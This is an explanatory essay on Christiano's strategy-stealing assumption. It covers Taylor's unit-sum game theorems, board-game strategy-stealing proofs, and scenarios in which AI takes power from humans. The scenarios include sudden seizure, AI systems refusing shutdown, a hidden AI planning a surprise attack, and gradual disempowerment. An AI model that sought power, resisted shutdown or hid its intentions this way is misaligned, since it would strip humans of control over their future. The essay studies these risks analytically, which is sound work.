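# Sudden shifts of power from humans to AI, and the strategy-stealing assumption

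## The question and the argument in outline

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that a group of humans could use any strategy that a misaligned AI system with similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the assumption in 2019 in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He began with a simple case in which misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent, and asked what share of the future each would end up with.

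The hopeful answer is that humans and the AI keep their current shares of influence. Christiano credits the reasoning to Jessica Taylor, who worked it out for games in which the players' shares always add up to one. Suppose humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then the AI is in the same position as any one group, and each of the hundred players should expect about a hundredth of the total. Humans would keep 99 per cent on average across the possible outcomes.

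In game theory, "stealing" a strategy means using the same strategy an opponent could use. The humans don't need to see what the misaligned AI is doing, as long as their own AI can search for good plans equally well. Christiano's easiest example is money: if a misaligned AI has a way of getting rich, an AI working for humans can use the same method to make money for them. Other strategies are harder to copy. If someone gains influence by working with people who share their values, others can copy that plan only if their own values are at least as common. On Christiano's account, a majority can therefore steal this kind of strategy from a minority, but not the reverse.

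The opposing fear is that AI's power will grow faster than humans' power. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* breaks this into two steps. Humans start with all the power, so they must first hand some over by mistake and find that they cannot get it back, much as an investor loses money to a Ponzi scheme. At this step they lose only what they handed over. For humans to end up with almost nothing, the AI must then increase its portion faster than they increase theirs. Suppose an investor with $100 loses half of it to a rival, and the rival triples its money every year while the investor only doubles what remains. The rival holds 60 per cent of the combined wealth after one year, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. At the same rates, a rival that began with 1 per cent would overtake the holder of the other 99 in the twelfth year. The strategy-stealing assumption amounts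 to the claim that humans who start with a large majority of the power can roughly match the AI's rate of growth, which they must do to stay safe.

### Power, alignment and takeoff

Power here means flexible influence, which is influence over the future that its holder can decide how to use later, such as money, computing hardware or political control. Christiano insists on flexibility because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. This definition also narrows the worry, because an AI that uses its 1 per cent of the world's resources to make paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal, wastes that share but cannot use the paperclips to gain more influence.

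Wealth, meaning assets that other people recognise as someone's property, is narrower than power but usually brings power with it. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of how a few actors might come to dominate everyone else, treats economic, military and ideological power as all tending to turn into political power. But a person can keep their wealth and lose most of their power. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described someone who has a great deal of money on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never have any effect, and who cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

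An aligned AI tries to do what the people it works for want, though it may fail. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an AI that trades shares. If it tries to make money for its owner but loses some by misjudging the market, it lacks skill but is still aligned. A misaligned AI has the wrong objective, much like a competent employee who steals from the firm.

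Much misaligned behaviour would leave humans in charge. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. People might suffer badly, but the system does not try to control anything beyond the grid or stop humans from taking the grid back. The misaligned behaviour that threatens human control is power-seeking, which Carlsmith expects because power helps with almost any objective. A system that plans ahead and understands its situation would therefore tend to find money, computing hardware and its own continued operation useful, whatever its ultimate objective. As a small precedent, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps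 because these helped them win.

The argument below depends on alignment that is "robust and cheap". On robustness, Carlsmith contrasts a system that stays aligned on the inputs it happens to receive with one that would stay aligned on any input the physical world could supply. People can rely on the first kind only to the extent that they can predict its inputs. Alignment is cheap when the alignment tax is low, meaning that developers give up little performance, time or money to make a system aligned rather than merely capable. A high tax would put careful developers behind careless ones and handicap anyone using aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI.

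Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers often treat several ideas as one when they use the word. A takeoff can be fast in calendar time, be faster than past trends would have predicted, leave one actor far ahead of the rest, or speed itself up because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Carlsmith points out that these need not happen together, since progress could be very quick and still follow the earlier trend, with many developers keeping pace with each other. In 2021, Christiano guessed that it would take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. Others have guessed far less time.

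At the extreme, an uneven takeoff gives one party a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The size of the lead required depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could overpower the world of 2021 might fail in a later one, where humans have stronger defences and aligned AI systems to run them. Humans can also lose their position to many misaligned AI systems that compete among themselves, just as chimpanzees lost theirs to humans, who have no single ruler.

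### Three ways of losing power

In a sudden seizure, AI takes control despite human resistance, or before any forms. The means could include hacking, blackmail or weapons. Christiano told Filan that unless people took unusual care, AI systems would come to run most of the militaries that matter, and that a crisis might come when people decided to switch the systems off and the systems did not comply. Bostrom coined his term for this case.

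A fast but peaceful overtaking needs no such moment, because AI takes nothing from humans and simply accumulates power faster than they do. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers a historical parallel. Before the industrial revolution, most capital was land, whose yield varied within a small range, while trade was riskier and a relatively minor part of the economy. Factories brought much higher but less certain returns, and their owners could keep building more of them. Industrialists started with far less than the landowning class but soon surpassed it in effective wealth, without confiscating its estates. The losing side in such a race may even do well in absolute terms. The investor who doubles $50 every year has $1,600 after five years, but still holds a shrinking share of the total because other people's wealth grows faster. An AI could take a similar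 path. Carlsmith observes that a misaligned system might gain most of its power by selling goods and services that people want.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It can happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated plan among AI systems. Christiano's owner who is rich only on paper is an example, and he described something similar as his default picture of failure, in which the world gradually goes wrong while people understand less and less of what is happening.

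After a seizure, humans keep only what the victor allows. After an overtaking, they might still own everything they owned before, but it would be a small share of a much larger world. After gradual disempowerment, they could legally own nearly everything but have little say in how it is used. The boundaries between these cases are not firm. Christiano expected gradual drift mainly because he expected people not to push back very hard, and he thought that if they did, the same underlying failure would look more like an outbreak of violence. An AI that had grown rich through lawful trade would also be better placed to seize what it did not already own.

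### The argument in five premises

1. Humans hold nearly all wealth and power today.
2. If alignment is robust and cheap, misaligned AI has no competitive advantage, so humans keep about their present share.
3. Alignment is not solved, but AI labour could speed the work up.
4. A misaligned system could gain a large edge suddenly.
5. If that happens before the alignment work is done, the human majority may not save humanity.

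Only two of these claims describe the present: that humans hold nearly everything, and that nobody has yet solved alignment. Current evidence bears directly on both, though the first also depends on what counts as power.

Premise 2 is conditional. It could be true even if nobody ever makes alignment easy, just as it can be true that a vaccine would stop an epidemic when no vaccine exists. The premise relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. Good alignment lets humans use AI as effectively as a misaligned system uses its own abilities, so they can match its strategies, and this keeps the shares steady. A critic can attack any of these steps. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and puts a failure of alignment first, because if people can build smart AI but not aligned AI, then "build a very smart AI" becomes a strategy that serves only the machine's goals.

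According to premises 1 and 2, the reassuring half of the argument, humans start with a large lead and would keep it if a certain technical problem were solved without too much sacrifice. The rest of the argument is about whether the problem will be solved in time.

The sudden edge in premise 4 is a forecast, and so is the claim that AI labour could speed up alignment research. The two are connected, since the automation that might produce a dangerous system would also supply workers to help make AI safe. Christiano told Filan that the transition goes well only if AI systems are looking out for human interests while it happens. Those systems may do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time, so "too little time" has to mean too little useful alignment work before some misaligned system pulls ahead, not simply too few months. Carlsmith explains how speed makes this harder. When abilities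 climb quickly, people have less time to learn from small failures before large ones occur, and a lead of the same few months gives a larger absolute advantage.

Premise 5 is also conditional, and it rests on forecasts about how a contest between humans and AI would go. The majority can protect itself in two ways. It can match what the misaligned AI does, but this requires aligned AI of similar quality, which humans lack in the situation the premise describes. It can also stop the AI. Christiano thinks a large human coalition would do this in practice, since a majority that sees a minority doing something harmful doesn't need to copy it. For premise 5 to hold, this second defence must be able to fail as well, because humans notice too late, cannot agree on a response, or are too weak to carry one out. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* recounts the usual argument that humans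 would be too weak, in which a superintelligent system is extraordinarily good at improving its own design, breaking into software across the world, manipulating people and making money quickly. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog, argues that AIs of roughly human ability could be enough if there were sufficiently many of them.

Because premise 5 says "may", the conclusion is only that, if all five premises hold, present human wealth does not guarantee against a sudden loss of power before alignment becomes robust and cheap. The argument does not establish how probable such a loss is.

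Rejecting a premise does not always improve the outlook. Without premise 2, the reassuring half of the argument fails, and humans might lose their share of power even if alignment research succeeds. Rejecting premise 4 removes the worry about a sudden shift, but it does not answer the worry about gradual disempowerment or some arguments about deliberate power-seeking, such as Carlsmith's. His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070 and assumes neither a fast takeoff nor a single dominant machine. The first premise is that advanced planning systems become feasible, the fifth is that such systems permanently disempower nearly all humans, and the last is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 he put the chance that all six would hold at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than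 10 per cent.

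## The strategy-stealing assumption and the theorem behind it

Christiano named his assumption after strategy-stealing, a short proof from the mathematics of board games that the player who moves second cannot have a winning strategy. The proof works for two-player games that are symmetric, meaning that both players have the same moves available with the same results, and in which an extra move is never a disadvantage.

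### The argument in Hex, chess and Go

The mathematician John Nash devised the proof in the 1940s for the game of Hex. Red and Blue take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red wins with an unbroken red path from top to bottom, and Blue wins with a blue path from left to right. Once the board is full, exactly one player has such a path, so there are no draws.

Suppose the second player had a strategy that won against every opponent. The first player could colour any hexagon, ignore it, and then follow the second player's strategy, adapted to their own sides of the board. If the strategy ever called for the hexagon they had already coloured, they would colour another at random. The spare hexagon can only help, so the first player would win even against the second player's winning strategy. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no such strategy. In a finite game without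 draws one of the players must have a winning strategy, so in Hex it is the first. In noughts and crosses, where draws are possible, the same reasoning proves only that the first player can avoid losing.

Chess fails the condition about extra moves because it has positions, called zugzwang, in which the player whose turn it is would rather pass, since every legal move makes things worse. A first player who makes an arbitrary opening move may harm their own position, so the proof fails. Nobody knows whether perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, although White wins more often in high-level games. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that the argument would work if players could pass. White would play a winning move if there was one and otherwise pass. Black would then face the same position from the other side, with no winning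 move either, so White could always get at least a draw.

Go already allows passing. On an empty board with no points given to either side, Black, who moves first, could pass and then use any winning strategy that White had. But since the 1930s White has usually received some points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. Black can give up the first move by passing but cannot get the komi, so even a few points make the game asymmetric and invalidate the proof.

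Even where the proof works, it only establishes that a winning move exists, not which move it is. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved that finding this move is PSPACE-hard for two broad classes of games, one modelled on Hex and one on a chocolate-eating game called Chomp. This means that finding it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-hard problems.

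Bodwin and Grossman's proof for the Hex-like games starts from a partly filled Hex board, because earlier work had shown that deciding who wins from such a position is PSPACE-hard. They build a larger symmetric game out of two copies of the board and two tokens, *r* and *b*. A player wins by claiming both tokens, by claiming *r* and completing a Red path on either board, or by claiming *b* and completing Blue paths on both. The game has no draws, so strategy-stealing guarantees the first player a winning opening move. Taking *b* is the only winning opening if Blue would win the original position, and is not a winning opening if Red would. Anyone who could quickly find a winning opening could therefore quickly tell who would win the original position.

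In ordinary play, too, a player can have a winning strategy without knowing it. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), an analysis written under the guidance of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, gives the example of gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. The strategy-stealing argument proves that the first player can always avoid losing, but the second player routinely wins games between humans.

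### Taylor's two theorems

The board-game proof covers two equal players who take turns and then win or lose, but Christiano asks about a large side and a small side that end up with different amounts of influence. For this he relied on Jessica Taylor's theorems about unit-sum games.

In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players submits an action from the same set of options. The result can also depend on *X*, some fact about the world that the players may not know. Player *i* receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x is the true value of *X* and a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions. No share is negative, and together they make up the whole:

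s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and every player belongs to exactly one. A coalition's policy assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members could take, so they can coordinate, for example by all acting on the same coin toss. Taylor's theorems concern a coalition's expected share, and she looked for guarantees that hold whatever *X* is.

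**Theorem 1.** For any number of players and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can get at least 1 − ε of the expected shares.

Taylor proved this with a guessing game. Each of *n* players names a number from 1 to *k*, and those who named the most popular number split everything equally, with ties going to the lower number. A majority coalition picks a number at random and has all its members name it, which makes it the most popular. An outsider has a 1 in *k* chance of naming the same number, and one who does gets at most 2/*n* of the total, because more than half the players are sharing it. There are fewer than *n*/2 outsiders, so together they can expect at most 1/*k* of the total. If *k* is 100, a coalition of 51 players out of 100 can expect at least 99 per cent.

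This shows that no strategy guarantees a minority a worthwhile share in every game, although majorities do not always do so well. If humans ever fell to 49 per cent of the players, they would have no mathematical guarantee of keeping that share. Taylor therefore looked for a general guarantee for majorities.

**Theorem 2.** Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. In a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares, whatever *X* is, given the other side's policy.

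Suppose 90 players face a coalition of 10. The 90 divide into nine teams of ten, and each team adopts the opponents' policy but makes its random choices independently. All ten teams now use the same policy, and the game treats all players alike, so each team must expect the same share. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so the opponents can expect at most a tenth, which leaves at least nine-tenths for the majority. The general proof is the same with *k* − 1 teams. If the majority doesn't divide evenly, the players left over can do anything, and whatever they win counts towards the majority's total.

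If the majority can form *q* full copies of the opposing coalition, it can guarantee itself *q*/(*q* + 1) of the expected shares.

| Majority's part of the players | Opponents' part | Full copies | Left over | Expected share the majority can secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | none | 99% |
| 97% | 3% | 32 | 1% | just under 97% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | none | 80% |
| 70% | 30% | 2 | 10% | two thirds |
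| 60% | 40% | 1 | 20% | one half |

For a majority above 90 per cent, the guarantee is always within one percentage point of the majority's share of the players. The gap is much larger for small majorities, and one just short of two thirds is guaranteed only half. The theorem therefore protects humans well while they hold nearly everything, but this protection weakens faster than their lead shrinks.

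The majority in Theorem 1 also needs to keep its number secret, since outsiders who learned it could name it too. Taylor thought this implausible for a large coalition, because a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Theorem 2 avoids the problem because each team has to coordinate only within itself and is no larger than the opposing coalition, which has to do the same.

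All of these guarantees hold only on average. If one of a hundred equal players will win everything, and 99 of the players are human, there is still a 1 per cent chance that humans end up with nothing.

### How two players can beat three

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that in some games a majority cannot do better than Theorem 2 guarantees, however cleverly it plays. In his example, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays one dollar, and the players who chose the less common colour divide the money equally.

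Two of the players form a coalition, one choosing red and the other blue. The remaining three also work together. If all three choose blue, the trio loses $3. The pair's blue member loses $1 and their red member collects $4, which leaves the pair $3 ahead. The trio does better by splitting, with two on blue and one on red. The three players on blue then pay $1 each and the two on red receive $1.50 each, so the trio loses 50 cents and the pair gains 50 cents. The totals are the same if the trio chooses all or mostly red. The trio loses money even if it sees the pair's choices before making its own.

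To turn this into a unit-sum game, Armstrong added 1 to every player's result and divided by the number of players. In the better case for the three, their total of −0.5 becomes (−0.5 + 3)/5, or one half. They make up 60 per cent of the players and get 50 per cent of the shares, which is exactly the share Theorem 2 guarantees them.

The three can copy the pair by putting one member on red and one on blue, but their third member then always makes one colour more common and ends up in the losing group. The odd member hurts them, rather than being a majority, since in a seven-player version a coalition of four can beat the other three by splitting evenly between the colours. Armstrong's general version uses as many colours as the minority has members, and shows that Theorem 2 cannot be improved for a majority of any size. For instance, with ten players and three colours, a coalition of seven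 against three gets at most two thirds.

### What Christiano's assumption adds

Christiano's exact definition of the strategy-stealing assumption is that for every strategy a misaligned AI could use, a similarly sized group of humans has an "analogous strategy" that would give them "a similar amount of flexible influence." This is a claim about the world, and it goes beyond Taylor's theorem in several ways.

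The assumption replaces the theorem's players with resources. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* describes this as assuming that a coalition's ability to gain influence is directly proportional to the resources it controls. The human groups must also be able to use their resources in the same ways the AI uses its own. If the AI's 1 per cent is mostly computing hardware and the humans' 99 per cent is mostly houses and farmland, the humans cannot divide into 99 groups that can each do what the AI does.

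The total also has to be fixed. Christiano defended something close to this in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He reasoned that the long-run future depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence different preferences have over the choice among them. The possible outcomes depend mostly on distant stars that humans cannot yet affect. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions change the date by only decades, which is little compared with the billions of years that astronomical events take. He also expected groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time, because they could all gain by changing an inefficient one, though he noted that bargaining can fail. If the total hardly changes, present decisions matter mainly by changing whose preferences count for more or by causing extinction. A contest over shares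 is then a reasonable first model, but extinction is a large exception, and *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* objects that technological races are plainly not zero-sum.

Taylor's game has no counterpart to flexible influence, because it does not distinguish between kinds of share. A misaligned AI with a fixed goal can plan for that goal directly, whereas humans have to keep their options open. The assumption is that this puts humans at little disadvantage. Christiano's main reason for thinking so is that gathering resources works in much the same way whatever the resources are for.

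He also described a case where this reason doesn't apply. Someone in a parliament with obscure rules might find a manoeuvre that favours one set of values, and people with other values could not use it. Humans might have to copy at a higher level, by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament whose rules favour nobody, but Christiano was unsure that even this would work. He said that strategy-stealing had no clean argument behind it but was plausible enough to treat as a default while looking for ways it could fail, and that people might abandon the default if they found enough of them.

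### Copying a strategy and finding one

In the proof of Theorem 2, the majority copies a policy that it already knows. Taylor thought this would be difficult to apply to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, such as their location. A plan to dig at a particular spot is no use to a player who is somewhere else, but a method such as surveying the nearby land and digging where the ore is richest might work for both players. Taylor therefore suggested treating an action in her game as a method for turning a player's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. She didn't know how to work out such a method from another agent's behaviour and left this as an open problem.

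The usual reply is that the argument, as in Hex, only requires an equally good strategy to exist for the other side, not that anyone copy one. Christiano took this view in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where he expected an aligned AI to search for plans in the same way as a misaligned one, using the same facts about how to gain influence.

When *X* is known, a classical result supports this reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers contests in which two sides with finitely many options compete for a fixed total. If one side can secure a certain share against any policy when it knows that policy in advance, it also has a single randomised policy that secures the same share without that knowledge. The majority in such a version of Taylor's game would therefore not need to learn its opponents' plans. If *X* is unknown, however, the problem returns. Suppose everything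 goes to the players who correctly name the colour of the sun, and only the small coalition knows the colour. The majority can then match the coalition only by copying its answer. A misaligned AI would have the same kind of advantage if it knew something important about the world that humans and their AI did not.

Secrecy can also undermine the symmetry the theorem requires. One commenter imagined a misaligned AI that hides until it can destroy humanity in a single attack that nobody can block. Humans could match this strategy by destroying the AI first with overwhelming force, but only if they knew it existed. Taylor's model can represent a long contest by treating a complete plan as one action, but it cannot represent a contest in which one side plans a surprise and the other has no chance to prepare its own.

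Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of his eleven ways the assumption could fail, questioned whether the two AIs could use the same search procedure. A misaligned AI plans for its own long-term goal, while an aligned AI of the kind Christiano wanted to build would serve its users' nearer-term wishes, including their wish to stay in control. Dai argued that if the users were poor judges of which resources would matter, their AI would do worse than a rival that planned far ahead for itself. Christiano answered that the users' nearer-term wishes could include gaining flexible influence and staying in control of it. He argued that even an AI that knew nothing about its users' values should at least be able to look for plans that help with many long-term goals. If the users expected other agents' resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI could serve them better by gathering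 the same kinds of resources.

Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that the program is getting the better position, and know that a good reply exists, but be unable to find it without handing every decision to a program of their own that plays only to win. Humanity would similarly have to hand every important decision to an AI, and might then lose the control that alignment was supposed to preserve.

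The hardness results of Bodwin and Grossman apply to both sides, so they support Dai's point less than they seem to. If the best strategy is too hard to find, a misaligned AI cannot find it either. Humans can keep their share without perfect play, but they need AI that searches as well as the misaligned AI does, and they must be willing to let it act on what it finds. The dispute between Christiano and Dai is therefore mainly about whether aligned AI can be that good while humans remain in charge.

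### How strongly Christiano made the claim

The word "assumption" has caused some confusion. Dai thought people were using it for a research goal, making strategy-stealing true, and argued that this goal made sense only if success was not too difficult and would give humans most of what they really wanted. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of an argument, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome", and that he would welcome another name for the goal. Dai then pointed out that even this example needs more than the original definition, because keeping 99 per cent of flexible influence leads to a good outcome only if humans use it well.

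Christiano concluded in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but is close enough to true that people can act as if it were and then study the risks from its failures. He also valued the assumption because it gives alignment researchers an easier target. They can aim for AI that keeps its users competitive while the users work out what a good future looks like, instead of AI that starts with that understanding.

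*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* is more sceptical, arguing that Taylor's theorems give Christiano's model only weak support. Theorem 1 concerns a very specific game, and Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size and advance knowledge of the other side's strategies. The objection to Theorem 1 is fair but matters little, since Taylor used that theorem to show what minorities cannot guarantee. The objection about size is even weaker, because Theorem 2 covers every majority and gives a large one nearly its full share. The need for advance knowledge is a more serious objection, at least when the misaligned side knows things about the world that humans do not.

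The same analysis gives reasons to doubt that the real contest is symmetric. A much more intelligent AI may have options that no human group has, and some values may be easier to pursue than others. It concludes that making the assumption true would require solving most of the alignment problem, so making this a separate research goal would not make the work easier. It argues that the idea is still useful where success depends mainly on one resource that everybody can use. In the video game StarCraft, for example, the two sides have different units and limited information, but the player with the larger income usually wins in the long run. Computing power might play a similar role in a contest between AI systems.

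Other readers disagreed about whether to keep the assumption. A reviewer for a collection of the best LessWrong posts of 2019 thought Christiano's essay gave persuasive evidence that the assumption was mostly false, but still recommended including the essay. A commenter on the 2021 analysis accepted that humans would keep their share if the assumption held, but judged it "more-or-less totally false" and thought people should stop spending time on it. Another reader agreed that humans would probably keep 99 per cent of resources if they started with that share, had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves, but could not easily see how the world would reach that position. This reader usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway.

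## What it means that humans hold most wealth and power

The premise that humans hold nearly all wealth is true almost by definition, because surveys of wealth count only what people own and would leave out any wealth an AI held. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the Swiss bank, covers 56 markets with more than 92 per cent of the world's wealth. It counts people's financial and non-financial assets minus their debts, according to CTV News' *Record number of new millionaires in 2025, says UBS* (2026).

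Wealth is very unevenly divided among humans. UBS's *Understanding the forces shaping wealth today* puts 35.7 per cent of personal wealth in the United States, and more than half in the United States and China together. Just over 41 per cent of adults own less than $10,000, according to UBS. AdvisorAnalyst's *The Global Wealth Report 2025 by UBS* reports that 60 million people, or 1.6 per cent of adults, held 48.1 per cent of all wealth in 2024. In 2025, 2,919 billionaires held $15.8 trillion between them, according to Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Reaches All-Time High In 2025* (2025).

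Humans also own the computing hardware used for AI, though mostly indirectly, as shareholders in companies. Much of it belongs to a few large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. AI developers rent a good deal of this hardware, so its owners often don't decide what runs on it.

AI systems have no general legal right to own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* treats owning property, making contracts and bringing legal claims as rights that an AI might try to persuade humans to grant. For now, an AI that handles money does so on behalf of the person or organisation that legally owns the money.

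### Title, control and taking control back

A haulage company could have human shareholders while AI does nearly all the work. The AI sets prices, plans routes, buys lorries, negotiates with suppliers and writes the reports that the directors read before they vote. The shareholders legally own the company, so they are entitled to its profits and can elect the board, but the AI has day-to-day control. Whether the shareholders still have power over the company depends on whether they could take back that control by giving the AI different orders or replacing it.

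To do that, they would have to discover that something was wrong, even though their information comes from the system they need to check. Enough of them would have to agree on what to do. They would need another way to run the company, which gets harder to find once nobody remembers how to plan the routes. Finally, if the AI resisted, someone would have to enforce their decision.

An aligned AI would help its owners stay in control of their wealth. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano gave an example of what an owner might ask for: "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". An AI that did both would report honestly and make sure it could be replaced. An AI that only made money might produce the same accounts for years, and its owners would find out that they had lost control only when they tried to overrule it.

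Wealth statistics don't show whether humans control the wealth they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI spends without supervision, and what share of GDP it produces, counted separately from labour and capital. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that people had handed over only a few choices, such as product recommendations and some trading and logistics, and that individual humans still guided most economic activity. On that evidence, humans had most of the control as well as the ownership, but control can shift much faster than ownership.

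Shareholders already own companies they don't run or understand. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author said that he had very little sense of what his own stocks were doing, and that many chief executives seemed not to understand most of what went on in their companies. A commenter agreed but pointed out that companies still act roughly in their shareholders' interests, and that people are happy to buy the shares. He expected AI-run companies to keep returning most of the surplus to their owners. This is a good argument if the AI is aligned, but the record of existing companies is less reassuring if it isn't, because shareholders can sack or sue human managers, and those managers need a salary.

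### Whether humanity is one coalition

A figure for what "humans" own adds together the holdings of states, companies and families that compete with one another. Their rivalry matters less for Taylor's second theorem than one might expect, because the human teams that match the AI need not trust each other.

The protection weakens if a large human group ends up on the AI's side. Suppose the United States handed its decisions to an AI that turned out to be misaligned, and the AI came to direct everything Americans own. If wealth stands in for Taylor's players, the AI's side would hold 35.7 per cent and everyone else 64.3 per cent. The others could form only one full copy of the AI's coalition, so the theorem would guarantee them half of the expected total. One country's mistake would have reduced the human side's guarantee from nearly everything to half, even though the others had lost nothing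 of their own.

Rivalry makes such mistakes more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to hand decisions to AI because those that keep humans in charge will fall behind. Christiano said in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* that he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". He thought this could happen even after researchers had worked out how to align AI, because some people would not bother to use the solution.

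Christiano also lists value drift between generations as a way the assumption could fail. People die and leave their resources to others with different values, while an AI with a fixed goal can keep using its resources for that goal. After several generations, humans might still hold 99 per cent of the world's influence but use it for purposes that people alive today would reject. Whether that counts as a loss is partly a moral question. Most people accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them, but they might object if the grandchildren got their values from AI systems built to hold users' attention.

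The list also includes institutions that pursue their own ends. The directors of the haulage company might expand it because companies reward expansion, even if no shareholder, customer or director would be better off. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described in his comments on the paper how this could happen in a government. The government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and its factions fight over whether the AI should care more about world peace or domestic interests. The AI gets muddled instructions and ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, while everyone else is permanently pushed aside. The AI may still be roughly following its instructions. Duvenaud suggests that the misalignment of civilisation may be a "second alignment problem".

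Humans as a group could keep their whole share of wealth and power while most people lost theirs. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns the total held by humans, so it could remain true even if the 1.6 per cent of adults who are dollar millionaires came to own everything that humans own. "Humans keep 99 per cent" would describe both that future and the very different one in which everybody kept what they have.

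### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that human ownership will continue to mean what it does today. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to look after people. They consider this dependence the more important reason, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

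In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most money therefore reaches people through their work and returns to the economy when they buy things they want. The paper's example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want an income, and the customer can pay mainly because she does useful work herself. If AI did all these jobs for less, including hers, she would lose her wages, and companies would have less reason to make what she likes.

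States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its population risks losing the loyalty of its police and army, who come from that population and can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Automated security forces would remove much of this risk. The closest existing case of a state that depends little on its people is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or other outside income instead of taxes on its citizens. Citizens of such states tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep elites and the military loyal.

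The comparison with rentier states supports the mechanism but leaves its strength uncertain. Even these states need human soldiers and clerks, so the effect could be larger once AI replaces those workers. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive after some of the dependence that helped create them is gone.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Beliefs that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with their communities, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive even if its human followers died.

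A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them, so the economic problem would become a political one. They also point out that companies can use economic power to buy political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and that companies profiting from AI would have every reason to do the same.

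The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well while their share of influence shrinks. For example, the haulage company's dividends might rise every year even as nearly all its lorries carry parts between data centres for other AI-run companies. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get what they need, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

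Neither outcome requires any AI to seek power. The directors of each company would only have to notice that human staff were slowing it down. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud agreed with the interviewer that human involvement would add delays and errors in factories and offices redesigned around AI. Strategy-stealing is hard to apply to this argument, because there may be no misaligned opponent whose strategy humans could match. According to the paper, aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would therefore not be enough.

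### Advisers, shareholders and courts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this last claim in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that the failure was plausible if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

In Greenblatt's basic story, aligned AI systems represent humans who own capital. Because AI makes good representation cheap, these systems can look after their clients' interests in great detail, and something like the strategy-stealing assumption holds. People who save rather than spend can then expect to keep about their initial share of influence, even if they never coordinate.

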